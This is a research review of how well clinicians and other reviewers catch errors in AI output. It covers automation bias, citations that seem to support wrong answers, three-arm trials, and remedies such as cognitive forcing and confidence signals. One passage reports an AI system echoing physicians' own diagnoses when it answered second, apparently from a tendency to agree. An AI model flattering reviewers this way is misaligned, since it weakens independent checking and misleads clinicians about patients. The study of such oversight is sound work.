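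The reason for the effect is also uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers who thought the strict algorithm competent. But they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's whether the marks were harsh or lenient, which fits poorly with that explanation. They asked for these ratings only after the teachers had entered their own marks, and they call the analysis suggestive. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between subgroups were uncertain.

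People who run surveys have long dealt with a similar problem in dependent verification, where one clerk checks another's coding of an answer while looking at the first clerk's code. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) applies ideas from that work to a study of 2,784 people checking AI suggestions about companies' greenhouse gas emissions. These ideas transfer easily to AI, which suggests that much of the problem lies in seeing someone else's answer first.

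The objection therefore seems largely right about the cause. It matters less to a clinic deciding whether to use the drafts, since its doctors will make the same mistakes whether or not "automation bias" is the right name for them. A doctor may ask a colleague about two patients in a day, but she gets a draft for every message. The objection does affect what the clinic should do. If doctors make these mistakes because they trust machines too much, more warnings about AI might help. If any plausible wrong answer misleads them, they need a quick way to check the facts.

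### When a citation seems to support the answer

Having the model show its sources can make checking quicker. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use these sources. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, physicians first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and finally kept or changed their own.

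This study used the model's own errors and citations instead of planting errors. The errors were therefore more realistic than invented ones, but there were few of them, and the researchers could not choose which wrong answers came with convincing passages.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Some of the corrections may have come just from thinking about the question a second time, and the study had no group that did this without CORA. Of the two tests of oversight, the physicians passed the comparison with their own unaided answers but not the comparison with CORA alone, which was right on 86.4 per cent of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample.

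Chanda and colleagues used two measures of what they call appropriate reliance. Both exclude questions that the physician and CORA initially both got right or both got wrong, because following CORA's advice on those questions could not make the physician's answer better or worse.

- *Relative AI reliance* applies when the physician was wrong at first and the AI system was right. It is the share of these cases in which she switched to the right answer.
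- *Relative self-reliance* applies when she was right at first and the AI system was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her own answer.

An ideal reviewer would score 100 per cent on both. One who always follows the machine would score 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and one who ignores it would score zero on the first and 100 per cent on the second. The physicians scored 64.3 and 64.6 per cent, so they neither always followed the machine nor ignored it. The results change when the cases are split by whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

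| Physician's view of the passages | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support the wrong one, but almost never when the passages looked irrelevant. A passage that seemed to support a wrong answer may only have been about the right disease or drug, without containing the fact that decided the question. Chanda and colleagues think such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it looks like something the reader has verified.

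The last column is based on 48 decisions. The 34.8 per cent has a confidence interval from 17 to 53 per cent, which is still well below the interval for the 92 per cent. The direction of cause and effect is a bigger worry than imprecision. The physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so one who was already half persuaded might have read a vague passage generously, while one who was sure of her own answer might have dismissed it. The researchers had asked them to judge the support separately from whether the answer was right, and repeated this above every rating, but people may not be able to do so. The decision could therefore have partly determined the rating, rather than the other way round.

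It was also quite reasonable for physicians to trust a passage that seemed to fit. Among the cases in the table, CORA was right in 121 of 144 (84 per cent) when the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67 per cent) when she did not. Even without apparent support, CORA was right twice as often as the physician in these disagreements, yet physicians with a wrong answer switched only a third of the time. If physicians had adopted CORA's answer in all the cases in the table, they would have gained 171 right answers and lost 48, a net gain of 123. They actually gained 110 and lost 17, a net gain of 93. By this count, they switched too rarely. But a reviewer who always switches adds nothing to the AI system, and the errors she lets through would be those with the most convincing evidence beside them.

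The table also accounts for only 17 of the 23 answers that changed from right to wrong. In the other six, CORA must have been right, and the physician moved away from an answer they had agreed on. Automation bias cannot explain those six changes, so not every harmful change should be attributed to bad advice. Unconvincing passages may have made the physician doubt a correct answer, or she may just have changed her mind.

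The two reliance measures make it easier to predict the effect of a different AI system. In the earlier example of an audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician was wrong in 80 and only the AI system was wrong in 60. If she switched and held firm at the rates in the bottom row, she would correct about 51 of her own errors and adopt about 21 of the system's. Her error rate would fall from 9.5 to 6.5 per cent, slightly below the AI system's 7.5. With both rates near 64 per cent, advice would do net harm only if cases where only the system was wrong outnumbered cases where only she was wrong by more than about 1.8 to one. The rates would probably change with a much worse system, however, because people notice some of its errors.

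The measures require the reviewer's own first answer. A doctor who reads a finished draft usually hasn't written down an answer of her own, and asking for one makes her think about the case first. The study may therefore make physicians look more independent than they would be in a clinic, although Schlicker and colleagues found that recording an answer first did not stop people from abandoning it.

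Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the causes. Researchers would show correct and incorrect answers with a passage that supports the answer, a passage that contradicts it, a passage that is only on the same topic, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that citations raised people's stated trust in an answer even when the citations were chosen at random. That finding concerned laypeople's trust, so a new experiment would have to test whether citations also change doctors' decisions.

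### Messages, diagrams and code

A doctor answering patients' messages, unlike one choosing a diagnosis, may read a draft mainly for tone, and any error she misses goes straight to the patient. When Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on drafts of this kind, the doctors sent some that contained errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilot projects used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. But the studies often measured how much clinicians changed the text, which is a poor guide to how many errors they caught.

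*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a clinical trial, provides contrary evidence. It compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who had not. A program trained to tell the two kinds of note apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors therefore do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, a comparison of all the notes could easily miss an occasional wrong statement that a doctor had accepted, and it does not measure how often the chatbot was wrong.

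Other experiments have used puzzles and general tasks that need no medical knowledge. Two academics at the Wharton business school tested people on reasoning tasks in which a chatbot gave some wrong answers. In February 2026 they coined the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. The idea overlaps with automation bias but is narrower, because a person who surrenders never forms a view of their own. A radiologist who looks hard at a shadow, remains unsure and goes along with the AI system has shown automation bias, but she has not surrendered, because she formed a view and weighed it. Researchers cannot use relative self-reliance to detect surrender in someone who has no first answer to keep, so they need other signs, such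 as how long people spend on the problem or whether they can explain the answer afterwards.

Spatola reports that people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more over time than people whose system helped them to deliberate. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, this reliance made them less able to detect even obvious errors. His article gives no figures for this result, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect holds, a test on the first day with a new system will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch after a few months, and the format that saves the most time at first may later reduce vigilance the most.

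Noticing errors makes people more careful, but perhaps not careful enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts contained an induced error. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

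| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | 50 cents times the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows what the chance would be worth to someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as before and didn't mind risk. It falls by 20 cents from top to bottom, while the bids fell by only 6 cents. Low bids at the top are understandable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's. But the small difference between the groups' bids suggests that people adjust their reliance less than the error rate would justify. Participants had seen a summary of the tool's successes and failures, which a doctor signing discharge letters seldom gets.

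Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. AI systems have what researchers call a jagged frontier, meaning they fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. A tool that cannot draw three boxes in a row might seem unfit to draw seven. But average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, not a significant difference. This could be a problem for reviewers, since a mistake on something easy in one part of a draft might not make them check the rest more carefully. However, the experiment measured willingness to use a tool, and participants did not have to find errors.

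In programming, a reviewer can sometimes check code by running it, which a doctor cannot do with a discharge letter. But this can miss security holes, because insecure code usually runs normally until someone attacks it. In a 2023 experiment, Neil Perry and colleagues asked programmers to do security-related tasks with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. The researchers did not plant the faults, and the participants were writing code with help, not approving finished code. Having people approve finished AI-assisted code is becoming common. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. An experiment could test that rule by planting known kinds of faults in finished changes and counting how many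 the senior engineers found, with and without knowing that an AI system had helped.

### Whether generative AI makes the problem worse

Many people suspect that fluent, confident prose causes more automation bias than a number or a flashing light. Sánchez calls this plausible but says none of the studies in his review tested it directly. Comparing the Qazi trial with earlier experiments on classifiers does not help much, because the tasks, errors and scoring all differed.

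There is some reason to expect generated text to be worse. In Sánchez's interpretation, a radiologist can quickly check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis in prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A doctor short of time will tend to skip checking the prose. Chanda's results fit this idea, since physicians relied on citations, which seemed to offer a quick check, even when they were a poor check.

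But text can also give a sceptical reader something to dispute. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people who screened proposals for innovations with AI recommendations. When the AI system recommended rejecting a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who engaged more deeply with the recommendation overrode it more often, especially if it came with a narrative. The narrative may have helped them see where the argument was weak, or screeners who already disagreed may have spent longer reading it. An override may also be a mistake, so this is only modest evidence that prose can improve checking.

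Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis that may reconcile these results. It found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and the reader has a good reason to make the effort. In a draft, the statement "potassium was 5.9 on Tuesday" meets the first condition if the laboratory result is one click away. The statement "the overall picture favours a viral cause" does not, because the doctor has to assess the whole picture herself to check it.

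A direct test would give reviewers the same cases and the same wrong answers in different forms. One group would see only "pneumonia", another would see a paragraph of reasons for that diagnosis, and a third would see the same paragraph with a reference that seems to support it. A fourth group would work without AI. The researchers would then count right answers overturned and wrong answers corrected in each group, as Chanda and colleagues did. They would need to include some paragraphs with facts that a reader can look up and some that rest on judgement. If they used only one kind, they might find that generative AI makes automation bias worse, or better, but the finding would apply only to drafts of that kind.

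## Trials that compare people, AI and the two together

Planted errors show what happens when the machine is wrong, but a hospital also needs to know what happens across all its cases, most of which the machine should get right. Researchers therefore score people alone, the AI system alone and the two together on the same cases, which lets them run both of the earlier tests of oversight. They call this a three-arm design, after the "arms", or groups, of a clinical trial.

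The difference in performance between people with and without AI is a net effect. It combines the doctor's own mistakes that the AI system helps her correct, the AI errors she adopts and the correct advice she rejects. The difference can be large even if she catches none of the system's errors. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 15 cases in 100 wrong, and an AI system gets 2 wrong. If she copies every answer, she catches none of its errors, but her own fall from 15 to 2. Researchers would have to test the AI system alone to learn that she had added nothing. If an update then raised the system's error rate to 30 in 100, copying its answers would give her twice as many errors as working alone. The hospital could not have predicted this from the trial, which measured the net effect at only one AI error rate.

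Many studies don't report how the AI system did alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of them also reported the AI system's own results. The other 31 can show whether AI helped the clinicians, but not whether clinicians using AI did better than the AI alone.

Results for "AI alone" also depend on human work, because researchers usually write the prompt and a written case contains facts that a doctor has already gathered from the patient.

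### The average over 106 studies

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experimental studies, from medicine and other fields, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Researchers divide differences in scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, so that they can combine tests with different scales. On a test with a standard deviation of 16 points, if people alone averaged 70 and the AI system 84, the two together would average about 80.

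Fraser (2026), in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, describes the combination's shortfall as small. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers measure it against whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, sometimes only by luck, while a hospital has to choose between them before seeing the scores.

The average combines two opposite effects. Adding AI tended to improve people's results when they were better than the AI system at the task, but when the AI system was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI system's own. This is likely because people who are good at a task are also good at spotting wrong advice about it, while people who are worse than the AI system often overrule it when it is right.

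Combinations of people and AI also performed worse in tasks that required a decision, and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. In a decision, the person and the machine answer the same question and one answer has to be discarded, whereas in writing the machine can supply the structure and the person the knowledge of the case. One example is *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, in which thirty healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85 per cent of ratings were 4 or higher for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65 per cent for texts by physicians alone and 53 per cent for texts by AI alone.

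This result is complementarity, but the physicians revised the drafts instead of just approving them, and the outcome was a rating of validity, not a count of errors. A discharge summary also mixes the two kinds of task, because writing a clear account of the hospital stay is creation and choosing whether to list warfarin as a current medicine is a decision.

Most of the studies in Vaccaro's analysis predate the use of language models in clinics. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of clinicians who used such models and found much the same pattern, with assisted clinicians not consistently outperforming the model alone. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that assisted clinicians did outperform unassisted ones on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the benefit varied and publication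 bias may have inflated it.

Wang and colleagues also report that drafting with a model improved the quality of documents, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26 to 36 per cent. A reader who scores documents for clarity and completeness may therefore prefer one that contains an error, such as a wrong dose. Clinicians did not clearly save time either. In the three studies that measured it, they took an average of 0.4 minutes longer with a model, with a confidence interval from about 4 minutes less to 5 minutes more.

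### The same six cases, with and without a structured conversation

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew many doctors' attention to this problem. In the trial, held late in 2023, researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use ordinary reference works, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps.

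The physicians' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. All 22 surviving transcripts showed that the physicians had used the chatbot. Goh and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 did better alone partly because they had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians improvised theirs.

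The 92 per cent should be treated with some caution. It comes from only three runs through the cases, and the confidence interval for the model's advantage over unaided physicians is 2 to 30 percentage points. Only 4 of the 19 marks for each case were for the final diagnosis and next steps. Most of the rest were for evidence, which a language model will list at length. A physician who reached the right diagnosis but wrote only two lines would have scored poorly.

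A later trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. The physicians with GPT-4 did score higher than those without it, but according to Bokov and colleagues, they also took longer and did not do better than GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, but instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its answer with the physician's, and comment on where the two answers agreed and disagreed. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI system's opinion first. The other 43 wrote down their answers before seeing the AI system's, and could then revise their own.

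Physicians who saw the AI opinion first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who saw it after answering on their own scored 82. The second group's answers before seeing the AI opinion scored 75 per cent, which served as the score for unaided physicians. These physicians may have been less thorough because they knew that help was coming, although the unaided physicians in the 2024 trial scored almost the same. The AI system alone averaged 87 per cent, with a median of about 90. Its average was not significantly higher than the assisted physicians' score, but it was based on 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a difference of several points.

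The averages don't show that some answers got worse after physicians consulted the AI system. Among physicians who answered before consulting it, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. But there were fewer very low scores, which matters more for reliability than small gains on cases that were already going well.

Everett and colleagues credit the structured collaboration for the improvement over the earlier trial. A simpler possible explanation is that their physicians pasted in the whole case and received a full answer, while the physicians in the 2024 trial had to decide what to ask. To separate these explanations, a trial would need a group that received the full answer without the comparison and commentary. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI system failed to display the comparison in a tenth of the cases where it went second.

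The order of the opinions made no significant difference to the overall score, but physicians who saw the AI opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Similarly, Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that clinicians benefited more from considering the AI output alongside the case than from judging first and seeing it afterwards (summarised in Qian, 2026, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*). Both results may simply mean that people follow advice more when they see it early, which raises the score if the AI system is better than they are, as it was here, but could lower it if the system is worse.

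### Pooling answers and talking them over

Everett's system was instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's, but it did not reliably do so. This trial is the source of the earlier finding that the system listed all of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered second and in 3 per cent when it answered first. The sample was 58 cases, half from each group. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of the paper, that they compared both sets of AI lists with diagnoses from physicians who had answered unaided. The 3 per cent is therefore roughly the overlap to expect when the system has not seen any physician's answer.

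These percentages represent 14 and 1 of 29 cases, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. But the difference is large, and a plausible cause is that developers train language models partly on people's ratings, which tend to favor agreement. A physician who sees the model return her three diagnoses may take this as confirmation, although the model may only be repeating them.

In the comparison by Zöller and colleagues (2025) mentioned earlier, which Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians and models diagnosed 2,133 written cases without seeing anyone else's answers. Physicians and models tended to make different errors. Zöller's team then combined the answers by calculation, and groups that contained both physicians and models diagnosed the cases more accurately than groups of only one kind.

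*Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* gives a simple example of such pooling. The researchers asked clinicians for a confidence score on each scan, then took a weighted average of that score and the AI system's probability. Senior clinicians' scores had a weight of 50 per cent and junior clinicians' 30 per cent. If the AI system gives a 90 per cent probability of an abnormality and a senior clinician gives 30, the pooled score is 60. Accuracy was 97 per cent for the AI system alone, 96.8 for senior clinicians and 98.1 for the two pooled. In a test of 100 cases, pooling would gain about one case over the AI system alone, which is weak evidence of a benefit.

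Amoei's example of an audit shows why independent judgments matter. The clinician and the AI system disagreed on 140 of the 1,000 cases and were both wrong on 15. Following the AI system every time would leave 75 errors. A rule that weighed their confidence and chose correctly in 105 of the 140 disagreements would leave 50, fewer than either makes alone. But the rule can correct an error only when the two disagree. If the clinician reads the AI system's answer first and adopts its mistakes, or the AI system repeats the clinician's, some of the 140 disagreements become shared errors.

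Vaccaro's and Zöller's results can both be true because in most of the trials that Vaccaro's team combined, a person saw the AI's advice before deciding, while Zöller's calculation used answers that had not influenced one another.

Pooling, however, saves none of the clinician's time, because she still has to do the whole task herself. It also works only for answers that a program can combine, such as ranked diagnoses or probabilities, and not for discharge summaries. If no one reviews the final answer the program calculates, there is no human in the loop in the strict sense, even though a human contributed.

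In a lung pathology trial, pathologists agreed with each other more when they saw the same AI predictions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, once with an image model's predictions and once without, at least four weeks apart. With the predictions, agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.7 per cent, and the typical diagnosis took 18 per cent less time.

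Higher agreement is good if the pathologists have converged on the right answer, as they mostly had here. It also means that a second pathologist who sees the same prediction is a weaker check on the first. The predictions were reportedly wrong in 2.3 per cent of the 658 cases, or about 15. If so, a pathologist who accepted every prediction would have been right in 97.7 per cent of cases, six percentage points more than the pathologists who used their judgement. The trial is good evidence that an accurate system helps pathologists, but about 15 wrong predictions give little evidence of how often pathologists would catch its errors.

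### What people add as the models improve

The table shows how much of the gap between unaided clinicians and the AI system closed when clinicians had AI assistance. The last row comes from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, in which clinicians diagnosed difficult kidney cases. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among their top three.

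| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI opinion second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Nephrology trial, compared with GPT-5 alone | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The nephrology trial is the most recent of these. Its clinicians gained the most with the AI's help, about 20 points, but they still scored about 20 points below the AI system alone, the largest gap in these trials. They seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one, so most of the gap must come from good advice that they did not take.

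Radiologists have shown the same reluctance. The meeting report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure, but its help did not improve their average performance because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar called this "automation neglect". It can coexist with automation bias, since a radiologist who discounts AI advice in general may still accept advice that is wrong. AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the system was confident, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse.

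If an AI system gets better, a reviewer who behaves exactly as before can go from improving its results to making them worse. The first column of figures in the table below repeats the earlier calculation from Amoei's audit. In that calculation, the clinician switches to the AI system's right answers, and keeps her own right answers, at the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured, about 64 per cent each. The second column uses the same rates but invented numbers for a better system.

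| Per 1,000 cases | Original system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI system is right | 80 | 85 |
| Only the clinician is right | 60 | 20 |
| Both are wrong | 15 | 10 |
| Errors, clinician alone | 95 | 95 |
| Errors, AI alone | 75 | 30 |
| Errors, clinician with AI | 65 | 47 |

With the original system, she corrects about 39 of its errors and rejects about 29 of its right answers, so the pair does better than either alone. With the better system, she corrects only 13 errors, because there are fewer to find, but still rejects about 30 right answers, so the pair does worse than the system alone. To match it, she would have to accept its answer in about 85 per cent of the cases where only it is right, without getting worse at spotting its mistakes. In a two-arm trial, the better system would look very successful, because her errors fall by half.

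Her rates might change depending on how easy the better system's remaining mistakes are to spot. We can't tell from the trials in the table whether this happens with newer models. Bokov and colleagues tested eight language models on published cases from a medical journal, and GPT-5.6-Sol did best on every measure, but no clinicians worked with the models.

In an article described by epocrates, a medical information service, some doctors argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians at five cognitive tasks, even when the physicians control an AI system. Two of its four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The three-arm trials give the article's argument some support, since the AI system alone had the highest score in every row of the first table. But all of these trials began with a finished description of the patient. Everett and colleagues point out that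 real clinicians have to take the history, examine the patient and choose the tests, and that models may have an advantage on written cases because the cases resemble the text in their training data.

A clinician can also contribute by checking the description of the patient. In Everett's trial, the AI system stated that a patient had a fever. One physician objected that the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the system withdrew the claim. She could check this because the case included the temperature. If the written temperature had been wrong, neither she nor the AI system could have known, but a doctor at the bedside could have taken it again.

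## Experiments on ways to improve checking

The clinicians in the three-arm trials accepted some wrong advice and rejected a good deal of correct advice. A remedy may make reviewers more suspicious in general, so that they catch more errors but also reject more correct output. Or it may help them tell correct output from incorrect, for example by placing a laboratory result beside the sentence that relies on it. In signal detection theory, general suspicion lowers the reviewer's threshold for flagging output, while help with checking increases the reviewer's sensitivity. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it measures how reviewers respond to correct output as well as incorrect output.

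### Making reviewers think first

In the best-known test of cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system made suggestions but overlooked the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the questions. In the plain designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first.

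| Meals | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals, right ingredient found | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI system was wrong, but participants without AI still did much better on those meals. Over all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The table implies that when the suggestion was right, participants found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the plain designs and 67 per cent with forcing. That gap could be due to chance, but extra suspicion of the AI would also produce it. If the gap is real, and mistakes do equal harm whether the suggestion was right or wrong, forcing is worthwhile only when more than about one suggestion in five is wrong.

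Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to least like and trust the designs they did best with when the suggestions were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on a person's "need for cognition", which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. On the full task with wrong suggestions, forcing raised the success rate from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among the others it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

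Later results have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people use a reference document to edit AI answers to personnel questions. Forcing improved the texts overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Some participants added the AI system's answer to a correct answer they already had, even when the two contradicted each other. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Recording an answer first did not protect Schlicker's physicians either, and the order of answering made no significant difference to the overall score in Everett's trial.

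The results may differ because thinking first tells people more in some tasks than in others. Unaided participants found the right ingredient in half of the meals that the AI system got wrong, so thinking first often gave them a good reason to reject its suggestion. But a physician may remain unsure about a faint heart murmur however carefully she listens. In written work, people can also compromise by keeping both answers, which they cannot do with a list of ingredients. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by using the same forcing design on easy and hard cases. A study of 34 people could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

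### Warnings and confidence signals

A warning takes less of the reviewer's time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three changes to advice from GPT-4o. The first added a fixed reminder to verify the information, the second highlighted words the model had given a low probability, and the third left out the final answer so that readers had to work it out from the reasoning. Four hundred people each answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone first, then again with advice that was wrong about half the time.

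Bo and colleagues used nearly the same two reliance measures as Chanda's team. The first two columns of figures below give their results for the logic questions. The last two apply those rates to the hypothetical clinician from the previous section, who made 95 errors in 1,000 cases when working alone. In the first of these, the clinician works with an AI system that made 75 errors, and in the second, with one that made 30.

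| Form of the advice | Adopted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Errors with the original system | Errors with the better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 76 | 50 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 65 | 43 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 76 | 58 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 71 | 53 |

The last two columns are only rough because they apply results from logic questions to patients, and because the second measure includes cases where the person and the model were both wrong. But they illustrate how suspicion of the AI does more harm as the AI improves. Highlighting doesn't change the clinician's total number of errors with the original system, but it adds eight with the better one.

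The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed, and it did so only on the logic questions. None of the changes significantly improved the accuracy of final answers in either task. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that stays the same. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about the advice than when they had made the right one, so asking reviewers how sure they are may be a poor way to find their mistakes.

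A signal that varies from case to case should be harder to ignore. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a signal with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the mean of three scores from language models of different families.

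The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, averaged over all six cases (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals helped only on the three cases with errors, they raised scores by about 15 points on each. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the same research group, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points on the same kind of average. The signals may therefore recover about half of the loss, although the two trials used different models.

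The traffic light is a second AI check, so its value depends on how often the three models are right. They may spot errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors ChatGPT made on its own, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. A green light beside a shared mistake could make a physician more likely to accept it. A citation that seemed to fit had this effect in Chanda's study. The physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show whether the figure helped, and a general warning did little for the students in Skitka's study.

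### Explanations that a reader can check

Many designers add explanations in the hope that reviewers will notice faulty reasoning. The participants in Buçinca's plain designs had explanations and still found the right ingredient in only 8 per cent of the meals that the AI system got wrong. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations made things worse, but they did not solve the problem. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom assess each explanation and instead assume that a system that gives explanations is competent. If so, explanations will make people more likely to agree with the system's advice, whether it is right or wrong.

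The Stanford analysis that Spatola cites covered five experiments with 731 people, according to *AI Watchdog*. In these experiments, explanations helped only when checking was easier than solving the task. For example, finding the way out of a maze may take minutes, but following a marked route takes seconds, and a route that crosses a wall is plainly wrong.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a model, usually lack this property. They show a radiologist where the model found its evidence but not why that spot should worry her. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30 per cent of the AI ratings by one category, and the radiologists often followed the wrong ratings. The experiment had only two readers at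 each of three levels of experience, too few to show much about who needs more help.

Some researchers have combined explanations with forcing by showing only part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. It reports that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that partial solutions worked better than no explanation but less well than complete solutions. If a reader can easily check a full explanation, hiding part of it may only make checking harder.

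### Withholding doubtful output

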